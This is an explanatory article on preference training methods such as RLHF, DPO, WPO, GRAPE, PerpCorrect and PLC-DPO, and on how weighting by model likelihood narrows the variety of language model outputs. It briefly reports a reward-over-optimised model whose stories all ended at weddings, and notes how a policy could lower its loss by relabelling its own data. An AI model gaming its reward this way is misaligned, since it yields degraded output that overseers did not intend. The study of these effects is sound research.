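# Likelihood-weighted preference training and the narrowing of language model outputs

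## Likelihood, preference training and the loss of variety

Preference training adjusts a language model using judgements about which of two answers is better. Most chatbots go through some form of it. Some versions give extra weight to judgements that favour answers that were already probable under the model, or discard judgements that favour less probable ones. This may push models towards conventional answers, which matters most for requests with many good answers.

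Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tried the request "Write a metaphor about time" on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. A base model has been pretrained on text but not trained to follow instructions or preferences, so they gave it an opening ("Here is a metaphor about time: time is") and sampled a hundred continuations. Some comparisons recurred, but they ranged widely, from a rubber band to a worm. Chat models vary much less. The same paper prints one answer from each of twelve instruction-trained checkpoints (saved versions of a model), and all twelve compare time to a river. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 time metaphors from 15 recent models and found a river in 80.5% of them. The rest were spread across less common comparisons, such as sculptors,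 pickpockets, weavers and glaciers. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so it shows the effect at close to its strongest.

The base model already tended to use river metaphors before the later training, and an assistant-like context was enough to bring out this tendency. When Fortier and colleagues put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the base model's opening, 87% of its metaphors were rivers.

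The same thing happens with jokes. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), five separate requests for a joke about coffee all got the same joke, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged.

### From probabilities to preferences

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the response's likelihood. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, a model $\pi$ gives

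$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Long responses have tiny likelihoods whatever their content. Ten tokens with probability one half each come to about one in a thousand, and twenty such tokens to one in a million. To compare responses of different lengths, researchers take the logarithm and average it per token:

$$\bar{\ell}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

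Both responses now get the same score, about −0.69. Perplexity, $\exp(-\bar{\ell})$, expresses the same quantity on a scale that is easier to interpret. Here it equals 2, which is equivalent to having two equally likely tokens at every step. Low perplexity means predictable text. Zhang and colleagues use a base model's log-likelihood as a stand-in for how typical a text is, because pretraining fits the model to enormous amounts of writing. This is a reasonable proxy, but one quirk is that a single surprising word counts for less in a long answer than in a short one.

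Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually follows pretraining. Developers collect prompts with example responses and adjust the model to raise the likelihood of those responses, token by token. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows the combined effect of SFT and the later stages. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a deadline in a gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the full training, answers in two sentences and stops. Lambert credits SFT mainly with the question-and-answer format, and preference training with style.

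SFT shows a model what to imitate and nothing about what to avoid. Preference data fills that gap. A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, with a label marking one as chosen ($y_w$) and the other as rejected ($y_l$). The usual way to turn such labels into a score is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r$ and that raters pick the better one with a probability that depends on the gap:

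$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. A reward model is a network that developers fit to the labels by making the observed choices as probable as possible under this formula. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application to language models, fitted one to people's choices between two summaries of the same post. The formula doesn't account for why a rater chose a response, so if raters like familiar phrasing, such phrasing gets a higher reward.

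Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break it into collecting feedback, fitting the reward model and optimising the policy. The policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an update shifts probability towards the high scorers. The standard objective is

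$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, the starting point for preference training and usually the result of SFT. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) term is zero when the policy matches the reference model and grows as the policy favours responses that are improbable under the reference model. The coefficient β controls how strongly this divergence is penalised, and when β is small, the reward dominates.

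One reason to use the KL penalty despite that drawback is that a reward model is reliable only on text like the text it has seen. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) warns that a policy without the penalty can drift into gibberish that scores well. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* says that the penalty also encourages exploration and deters the policy from "collapsing to a single mode". Its early users therefore saw the penalty as a way to protect variety. However, a policy that stays close to a reference model with little variety will have little variety too.

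Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. The best policy under that objective has a known form, so the reward can be rewritten in terms of the policy's own probabilities, and training reduces to minimising a loss on the preference pairs:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

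In words, the chosen response should gain more probability, relative to the reference model, than the rejected one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compares several training methods, including SFT, which it runs on only the chosen responses, and DPO, which it runs on both responses in each pair.

Many recent pipelines add a stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which reinforces answers that pass a program's check. Two open model families, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, go through SFT, DPO and this stage in that order. Research on narrowing often uses them because they have public checkpoints after each stage.

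### What counts as narrowing

Narrowing is any loss of variety in a single model's responses. Mode collapse is the extreme case, in which nearly all samples are versions of one response. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) distinguish this repetition within a model from homogenization across models, where different models give similar responses. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies, both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of slim iPhone cases. Either effect can occur without the other. If one model always gives 97 as its random number and another always gives 42, both have collapsed, but their answers differ.

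Whether people's own writing grows more alike is a separate question, because it depends on how much of a model's text they keep. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites experiments in which writing with a model reduced the variety of content and brainstorming with ChatGPT produced less distinct ideas. Jiang and colleagues have a larger worry, that repeated exposure could homogenize human thought. Similarity among model samples cannot show whether this happens.

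Most measures of semantic diversity, the variety of meaning among responses to one prompt, use embeddings. An embedding model turns each response into a vector so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Embedding distance is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of responses. On a poem-writing task, Zhang and colleagues measured an embedding distance of 45.4% for the base model behind Tülu 3 70B, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of distinct outputs, so sixteen identical responses score 1 and sixteen wholly unrelated ones score 16. For Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues report that the score fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 at the end of training.

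N-gram diversity counts how many of the short word sequences in a set of responses are distinct, regardless of meaning. It can rise while embedding distance falls. On story prompts, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 used more varied wording than the base model, scoring 0.80 on an n-gram measure against 0.23, but its stories differed less in meaning, with an embedding distance of 0.20 against 0.54.

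Embeddings are also an imperfect measure of variety, because two answers to the same prompt score as similar partly for sharing a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues took pairs of answers that expressed different ideas and found that 20% to 32% of them exceeded a similarity of 0.8, a level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. For the time metaphors, they therefore had a language model label what each response compared time to, and computed an effective number from the labels. It was 6.23 across all 750 responses, but many of those offered several metaphors. Among the 617 that committed to one, it was 1.86.

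Some narrowing is the purpose of training. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into eight types by what would count as a useful difference between answers. A question about the largest Spanish-speaking country has one right answer, whereas a request to name any Spanish-speaking country has many. The number of divisors of 196 is fixed, but the method of finding it can vary. A riddle can vary in nearly everything, and advice on a Mother's Day gift can come from several points of view. A model that varied its account of why Isaac Newton is famous just for the sake of variety could misstate history.

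The two kinds of loss can be separated where a program can check the answers. Karouzos and colleagues computed embedding distance over all sixteen samples and then over the correct ones alone. A drop in only the first figure comes from removing mistakes. On a set of short programming problems, 38% of the loss persisted among correct outputs; on a test of following explicit instructions, 83% did. Jokes and stories have no correct subset, so the comparison has to rely on a judgement of quality instead. An automated judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an overview of the problem as users meet it, suggests that the problem persists because the improvement is obvious in a single answer, while the loss is visible only across many.

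### The 2022 report and its correction

The phrase "mode collapse" comes from earlier work on generative adversarial networks. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum report from an AI safety company, popularized it for language models. The report examined text-davinci-002, which OpenAI offered alongside the older base model davinci. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that there is no one answer to the question, often assigning more than 99% probability to a token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, whereas davinci's choices were fairly even with a slight lean towards 42.

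Raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities before sampling, added little useful variety to the answers to the bugs question. At 1.4 the answers hardly changed. At 1.9 they followed the same template at first, then soon became incoherent. The most likely token was so far ahead of the others that nonsense became likely before the sensible alternatives did.

*Mysteries of mode collapse* now opens with a correction saying that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, to which the report's original title had attributed mode collapse. OpenAI's documentation later described the method as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that human labellers had given the top rating. Those samples came from a mix of earlier models, so an indirect influence of RLHF is hard to rule out. The report also includes an anecdote about a model that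 was trained against a reward. Researchers at OpenAI had accidentally over-optimised it for positive sentiment, and all its stories ended up describing a wedding party.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up post from March 2023, repeated some of the tests on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The preference for 97 was gone, and across several prompts no model was consistently the most varied. A commenter objected that the post measured the spread of probability over the next token, which can stay wide even if every story ends at a wedding. The objection seems right. The episode shows that fine-tuning on highly rated text can narrow a model severely without any reinforcement learning, but it doesn't establish how much RLHF narrows one.

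### Where likelihood enters training

A developer can add likelihood to preference training deliberately, by giving more weight to preference pairs whose responses the model assigns high probability, or by removing or flipping labels that conflict with the model's own probabilities. Likelihood can also enter through the raters. Zhang and colleagues argue that people prefer the more predictable of two equally good responses, which they call typicality bias. A reward model trained on such choices learns the same bias, even though its training code doesn't refer to likelihood. Automated judges may share this bias. The training objective also depends on likelihood, since both the KL penalty and the DPO loss compare the policy's probabilities with the reference model's.

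These routes can operate together, so it is hard to tell which one narrowed a finished model's outputs. If a chatbot compares time to a river eight times in ten, any of them could be the cause, as could a habit from pretraining that SFT brought out. The explicit weight or filter is the easiest to study because a developer can switch it off and train again. Published methods differ a good deal in what they weight and which model supplies the probabilities.

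## Methods that weight or filter feedback by the model's own probability

Much preference data comes from models other than the one in training, because reusing existing pairs costs far less than sampling and labelling new ones. Researchers call such data off-policy, and use on-policy for responses that the model in training produced itself. An off-policy pair may compare two answers that the model would almost never give, and training on that pair is unlikely to change what users see. This is the basic reason for giving likely responses more weight. Other methods use likelihood to find labels that are probably wrong.

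### Weighting pairs by the current policy

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, start from a thought experiment. Take a prompt from the dataset and sample two responses to it from the current policy. If the dataset happens to contain a label for exactly those two responses, keep the pair; otherwise discard it. After endless repetitions, run DPO on what remains. Nobody could do this in practice, since a model hardly ever reproduces a long answer word for word. But each labelled pair would turn up at a rate proportional to $\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)$, so multiplying its loss by that product has the same effect without any sampling:

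$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(x, y_w)\, w(x, y_l)\, \log \sigma(m)\big].$$

Here the margin $m$ is the expression inside σ in the DPO loss. At each step, the algorithm recomputes the weights from both responses' probabilities under the current policy, then updates the policy on the weighted loss.

Because raw probabilities are small and variable, Zhou and colleagues use the per-token average, $w(x, y) = \exp(\bar{\ell}(y \mid x))$, which is one divided by the perplexity. This length normalization also makes the weighting much milder. Suppose two 100-token responses have typical token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. The first is about 80 million times as likely as the second, but its normalized weight is only 1.2 times as large. The thought experiment is a reason to count likely pairs for more, but not for choosing this amount.

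A further adjustment deals with prompts on which the policy is unsure. If many next tokens are plausible, each has a low probability, so even the policy's own samples get low weights. Zhou and colleagues want those samples to have weights near 1 on every prompt. Their default remedy, "sampled alignment", divides each token's probability by the probability that a randomly sampled token would have on average:

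$$w(x, y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2}\right).$$

With four equally likely tokens, each token's probability and the average are both 0.25, so the ratio is 1. With one token at 0.9 and another at 0.1, the average is 0.82, and the ratios are about 1.10 and 0.12. Without this adjustment, a request for a story would tend to count for less than a request for a fact. The adjustment reduces that gap between prompts, but among responses to the same prompt, the predictable ones still get more weight.

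Each update treats the weight as a constant, so no gradient passes through it. In the derivation, the weight represents how often a pair occurs, which isn't something to optimise. The loss is also positive, so if gradients did pass through the weight, training could lower the loss by making both responses less probable, without learning which one is better.

Zhou and colleagues trained on about 63,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with responses from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. They evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, in which an automated judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, was 20.6% after DPO and 24.4% after WPO for Mistral 7B, and 28.2% and 33.8% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. These are averages over five runs, with standard deviations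 between 0.5 and 1.4 points, so the gains are not just variation between runs. Sampled alignment contributed a good part of the Mistral gain, since WPO scored 22.0% without it. The weights also helped when combined with three other preference losses, though with one of them the gain was only 0.4 points.

The most informative experiment tested the two halves of the weight separately. Weighting by the rejected response alone did about as well as the full method, while weighting by the chosen response alone did worse than the full method and, in most settings, worse than plain DPO. The benefit seems to come from penalising bad answers that the model is likely to give. There is little sign that favouring chosen answers the model is already likely to give helps, so a developer worried about narrowing could probably drop that half of the weight with little loss in performance.

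WPO also lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Llama 3 scored 75.8% before preference training, 74.7% after DPO and 72.0% after WPO. When the training data mixed the model's own samples with GPT-4 Turbo's answers, it scored 75.1% after DPO and 66.7% after WPO. On the off-policy data, Mistral's score fell more than Llama 3's, but it fell less with WPO than with DPO.

### Keeping only the most probable response

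Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, apply likelihood one stage earlier, to supervised fine-tuning. Their method, GRAPE, uses no preference pairs in training. For each instruction $x$, it gathers a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate responses from existing datasets or from several other models, and keeps the one that the base model gives the highest probability:

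$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{R}} \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x).$$

The method then uses the selected responses for ordinary fine-tuning. Selection takes little compute, since each candidate needs only one pass through the base model and no training. The description of the method doesn't mention dividing by length. If the ranking uses the whole response's probability, it favours short responses as well as predictable ones.

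The method is meant to protect what a model learned in pretraining, which covers a far wider range of text than fine-tuning. Zhang, Dai and Peng argue that training on responses far from the base model's own distribution can distort what it has learned, and that training on closer ones does less harm. Their one direct test was to measure how far fine-tuning moves the model's parameters. Across three models, the most probable responses moved the parameters less than the least probable ones did, but the difference was under half a percent. This is weak support, although parameter distance is a crude measure of what a model retains.

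The benchmark results are stronger. In the first experiment, six models wrote extra solutions to about 80,800 coding, maths and logic problems, and the researchers discarded the solutions with wrong answers. They then fine-tuned four base models and averaged each one's scores on coding and maths tests. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 41.5 when trained on the solutions GRAPE selected, 38.8 when trained only on solutions from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest of the six models, and 31.7 when trained on a random selection three times as large. For Qwen2.5 7B, the averages were 56.7, 42.9 and 39.4. All the candidate solutions had passed a correctness check, so the advantage came from which of them were used for training.

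A second experiment used public training data from Tülu 3 and Olmo 2, keeping about 350,000 instructions that had at least two distinct responses. It took only the preferred responses from preference data. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 35.9 with GRAPE and 32.8 with a random choice among the same candidates. Another baseline averaged 30.8. The results table labels it "Highest", but it is evidently the lowest-probability choice described in the text.

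Discarding responses can still lower performance. In a smaller test with Mistral 7B, keeping only the closest solution to each problem gave an average of 29.8, compared with 32.7 for keeping all 280,000 original solutions. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.4 when trained on solutions from a fine-tuned copy of the same base model, compared with 36.8 on the original dataset, though such solutions should be ideal if closeness to the model were all that mattered. Zhang, Dai and Peng attribute declines of this kind to reduced diversity among the solutions, and conclude that fit alone is not enough. Their explanation is plausible, but they report no measurement of that diversity, and lower-quality solutions could have the same effect.

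### Finding and reversing doubtful labels

The remaining methods treat likelihood as evidence about whether a label is right. Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, look for pairs in which someone has swapped the chosen and rejected responses. Their method, PerpCorrect, compares the perplexities of the two:

$$D = \log \mathrm{PPL}(x, y_w) - \log \mathrm{PPL}(x, y_l).$$

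A large positive $D$ means the chosen response is much less predictable than the rejected one, which the method treats as a sign of a swapped label.

The method therefore depends on which model computes the perplexity, and a model without preference training doesn't work. When Kong and colleagues swapped 20% of the labels in a dataset, such a model's values of $D$ formed a single hump around zero, with correct and swapped pairs mixed together. They also used fourteen models to average $D$ over samples from four public preference datasets. The averages were small, and their sign depended on the dataset. Chosen responses were slightly more predictable than rejected ones in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and slightly less predictable in SHP.

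PerpCorrect therefore calibrates a helper model, which starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model that is about to receive preference training:

1. Train the helper with DPO on about 50 pairs whose labels people have checked.
2. Compute $D$ for every pair in the full dataset, and fit two bell curves to the values, one for correct labels and one for swapped ones.
3. Take the pairs with the lowest $D$ as they are and those with the highest $D$ with their labels reversed. Train the helper further on these together with the checked pairs.
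4. Repeat for several rounds, using more of the dataset each time, and keep the round in which the two curves overlap least.
5. Reverse every label whose $D$ lies above the point where the curves cross, then train the real model on the corrected dataset.

The comparison in the last step of the published pseudocode is reversed, so it would flip the labels with low $D$. This looks like a typo, because it contradicts the paper's explanation and the pseudocode's rule for choosing reliable pairs.

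Calibration with PerpCorrect greatly improves DPO when many labels are wrong. With 40% of the labels swapped, it raised Llama 2 7B's reward accuracy on held-out preferences from 53.2% to 94.9%. When only 10% of labels were wrong, the gain shrank to five points, and with reinforcement learning in place of DPO it disappeared. At 40% noise, accuracy was 81.4% with ten checked pairs and 95.4% with fifty. PerpCorrect roughly doubles the training time.

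PerpCorrect therefore favours whatever text the helper model learned to rate as probable from the checked pairs, rather than simply typical text. If those fifty pairs reflect a preference for conventional answers, the method will extend that preference to the rest of the data.

Other methods do without a helper and use the DPO margin $m$, which is positive when training has so far favoured the chosen response. In DPO, each pair's influence on the gradient is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, so the pairs that pull hardest are those whose labels the policy contradicts. This is useful if the policy is wrong and harmful if the label is. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, replace that factor with

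$$\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(1 + \alpha\,\sigma(m)\big).$$

At ROPO's usual setting of α = 14, the weighting factor is about 1 when the policy is undecided and falls to about 0.25 when the policy strongly contradicts the label. ROPO also discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss partway through training. In one test on a dataset of summaries, 60% of the pairs in this highest-loss group had artificially swapped labels, compared with 34% when the researchers ranked pairs by the ordinary DPO loss. This is a clear improvement, but 40% of the pairs marked for removal still had their original labels.

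Liang and colleagues acknowledge that filtering can remove important prompts, such as one meant to reduce occupational discrimination. To address this, they sample new responses to each affected prompt, treat them as worse than the original ones, and add back the new pair with the lowest loss. They expect this to make the model's outputs more diverse. They also suggest that a smaller α gives more diverse answers in dialogue, but the main text includes no measurements to support either point.

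Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, go further and let the margin reverse a label during training. They standardise it by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation, which gives a score $z$. Three numbers then compete for each pair:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{clean}} = a_{\mathrm{clean}} + \frac{z}{\tau_1}, \qquad \ell_{\mathrm{flip}} = a_{\mathrm{flip}} - \frac{z}{\tau_1}, \qquad \ell_{\mathrm{tie}} = a_{\mathrm{tie}} - \frac{|z|}{\tau_2}.$$

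The constants $a$ are starting weights, and τ₁ and τ₂ control how sharply the method reacts. A softmax turns the three numbers into shares that add up to one. The clean share weights the ordinary DPO loss, the flip share weights that loss with the label reversed, and the tie share weights a term that discourages a large margin in either direction. With equal starting weights and the main experiments' settings, a pair one standard deviation above the average is 91% clean, 6% tie and 2% flip, while a pair one standard deviation below is 91% flip.

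Several safeguards limit the damage from early mistakes. The first 7% of training uses plain DPO, and corrections then phase in gradually. For pairs with no dominant share, the loss stays close to the DPO loss. As in WPO, no gradient passes through the shares, because the policy could otherwise lower its loss by relabelling its own data.

The method first subtracts the running average from the margin, so $z$ measures agreement relative to the other pairs. A pair with a positive margin can still lean towards a reversal if most margins are larger, which may be why the method reverses so much. In one test with 5% of labels deliberately swapped, flip was the leading state for 26% of pairs. Those swaps were on what Cho and colleagues call hard pairs, and the flip share was lower on the swapped pairs (0.07) than on the rest (0.28). The flip share ranked swapped pairs above untouched ones more often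 than chance only at a 30% swap rate. In another run, with 20% of labels swapped, it separated the two groups fairly well, at 0.47 for swapped pairs and 0.20 for the rest. Some of the untouched labels were no doubt already wrong, and Cho and colleagues warn against reading the shares as an audit of the data.

Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, an automated judge preferred PLC-DPO's answers to those of a DPO-trained model 60.5% of the time on average. The next-best method averaged 55.5%. Three other recent methods finished within a point of 50%, about the same as DPO: Dr.DPO, which limits the influence of unreliable pairs; γ-PO, which sets a different target margin for each pair; and RE-PO, which estimates how likely each label is to be reversed. PLC-DPO's advantage depends on the data. It averaged 50.6% and 50.2% on two comparatively clean datasets, but reached about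 70% on a smaller set of benchmarks when 30% of their labels were swapped.

The tie state matters most for requests with many good answers. On MultiPref, a dataset that keeps each annotator's judgement, the average tie share was 0.081 when annotators were unanimous, 0.090 when they disagreed and 0.100 when most of them called a tie. The share rises in the expected order, but the differences are small, so even a pair that most people consider a tie would usually still train the model to prefer one answer.

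### Four kinds of signal

These methods read likelihood from different places, which matters for whether they favour conventional answers.

| Signal | Method | Changes while the model trains? | What the method does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the fixed base model | GRAPE | No | Keeps the most probable response |
| Probability under the current policy | WPO | Yes | Scales each pair's loss |
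| Perplexity difference under a calibrated helper | PerpCorrect | No | Reverses labels past a threshold |
| Margin between policy and reference model | ROPO, PLC-DPO | Yes | Weakens, drops or reverses labels |

Suppose a rater prefers a metaphor comparing time to a pickpocket over one comparing it to a river. If both were candidates for fine-tuning, GRAPE would almost certainly keep the river metaphor, because the base model assigns it a higher probability. WPO would keep the rater's preference but give the pair a low weight, because the pickpocket metaphor is unlikely. That weight could rise if training on other pairs made the pickpocket metaphor more probable.

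PerpCorrect would probably keep the label if the helper's checked pairs rewarded originality. If they rewarded familiar phrasing, it might reverse the label and train the model to prefer the river. The margin subtracts the reference model's probabilities, so it starts at zero however unusual the pickpocket is, because the policy and the reference model are identical at the start of training. It becomes negative only if the other pairs push the policy towards rivers. A method based on margins does not inherently penalize rare responses, but it can work against preferences that are rare in the dataset.

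The severity of the response differs too. A low weight weakens the rater's lesson, a filter deletes it, and a reversal teaches the opposite.

The papers that introduced WPO, GRAPE, PerpCorrect and PLC-DPO could not have detected such an effect, because none of them measured output diversity. A model that had lost all its variety could have scored just as well in their evaluations. Zhou and colleagues had a judge score answers one prompt at a time, and Zhang, Dai and Peng relied mostly on tests with checkable answers. Kong and colleagues reported reward accuracy. Cho and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so gives one fixed answer per prompt.

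### The case for likelihood weighting

The most general argument for these methods is that they focus training on responses the model is likely to produce. Training has a limited number of updates, and users won't notice if an improbable answer becomes even less probable. The WPO experiment with split weights supports this argument directly, since weighting by the rejected response accounted for most of the gain. GRAPE's results also support it, because the model learned more from solutions that suited it than from those of a much stronger model.

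A model's own responses are not always the best training data, however. Mistral 7B did slightly better on other models' responses than on its own, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the low quality of its samples. Both of their main models did best on a mix of the policy's samples and answers from GPT-4 Turbo. Zhou and colleagues suggest that outside answers supply information that the policy's own samples might never contain. This is also a reason to keep some improbable responses in the data.

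The second argument is that preference data contains many bad labels. Liang and colleagues cite studies that put the share of wrong or ambiguous labels at 20% to 40%. If the true share is near that range, treating every label as reliable is a serious mistake, and the policy's disagreement with a label is easily obtained evidence that the label may be wrong. In their experiments on summaries, swapping 40% of the labels cut Mistral 7B's win rate from 63.0% to 49.6% under DPO, but only from 79.0% to 75.8% under ROPO. ROPO was already 16 points ahead before any labels were swapped, which suggests that the original labels contained a lot of noise.

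This evidence is limited because the noise was mostly random. A randomly swapped label conflicts with the pattern in the other labels, so a model that has learned the pattern can detect it. But a minority's sincere preference conflicts with the pattern in the same way, so it can't be distinguished from a swapped label by margin or perplexity. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. On clean data, the ideal solution under the DPO loss gives A a preference probability of 60%, while the term that makes ROPO robust has its optimum at 100%. Random swaps don't move that optimum as long as they affect fewer than half the labels, but the optimum also doesn't reflect the 40% who preferred B. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss in the mixture partly for this reason, saying that softer probabilities could help avoid discrimination against minorities.

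The third argument is stability. When Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral 7B for five passes through the data, DPO's performance dropped sharply after the second, while WPO's held steady. They see this as a sign that the weights reduce over-optimisation, in which a model keeps improving on the training objective while its answers get worse. This stability would be useful to developers who don't know when to stop training.

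The protection doesn't extend to every setting. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained a speech model to prefer real recordings to its own output. They used speech recognition to estimate the share of words a listener would get wrong. The model started at 3.9%. With β at 0.1, the error rate was 4.6% after DPO and 4.8% after WPO. With β at 0.01, it was 29.8% after DPO and 25.6% after WPO, so WPO's weights reduced the damage only slightly. The choice of objective mattered far more, as two other preference objectives stayed below 4% at both settings.

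In the same study, Vu and colleagues define a weight with a different shape. They compare a target's average log-probability per token with that of the policy's own sample for the same input. If the target's average is lower by $g$, its support score is $s = \min(1, e^{-g})$, and its weight is $4s(1-s)$. The weight peaks at $s = 0.5$, where the target's typical token probability is half that of the policy's sample. Targets at least as predictable as the policy's sample have no influence on training, and those that are far less predictable have almost none.

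## How the training objective carries the prior forward

Ordinary preference training depends on likelihood before anyone adds a weight or a filter. The dependence comes from the KL penalty, whose effect on the best possible policy has an exact formula. Written out for a single prompt, the RLHF objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

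Now define a candidate policy that multiplies each response's reference probability by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) \exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) \exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Putting this in place of $r(y)$ in the objective makes the reference terms cancel, which leaves

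$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big).$$

The first part doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the single best policy. DPO has the same optimum. In both cases, the optimal policy's probability for each response includes the reference probability as a factor.

### Training as Bayesian updating

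Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by a factor for how well the evidence fits and then rescales. In their reading, the reference model is the prior, $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ is the factor for the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Reinforcement learning is one way to approximate that posterior.

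Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible response. They credit the penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity.

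There is good evidence that the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its reference model, helps keep its text fluent. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) tried a penalty that does not use the reference model. The small model OPT-1.3B stopped producing natural text, and its perplexity was about 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty.

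The claim about diversity needs qualifying, because a posterior can be much narrower than its prior when the evidence is strong. Here β sets that strength, and since $\exp(r/0.1)$ equals $\exp(r)$ to the tenth power, training with β at 0.1 amounts to counting the same evidence ten times. In ordinary Bayesian statistics the data determine how much the evidence counts, whereas developers choose β by trial. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on such choices.

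### Equal rewards and small gaps

The constant $Z$ is impossible to compute for a real model, but it cancels when one response is compared with another. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, build their analysis on the resulting ratio:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} \exp\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

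If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the ratio does not change. Suppose the reference model is 80 times as likely to compare time to a river as to a pickpocket, and the reward model scores both metaphors the same. The best policy is still 80 times as likely to choose the river, whatever the value of β.

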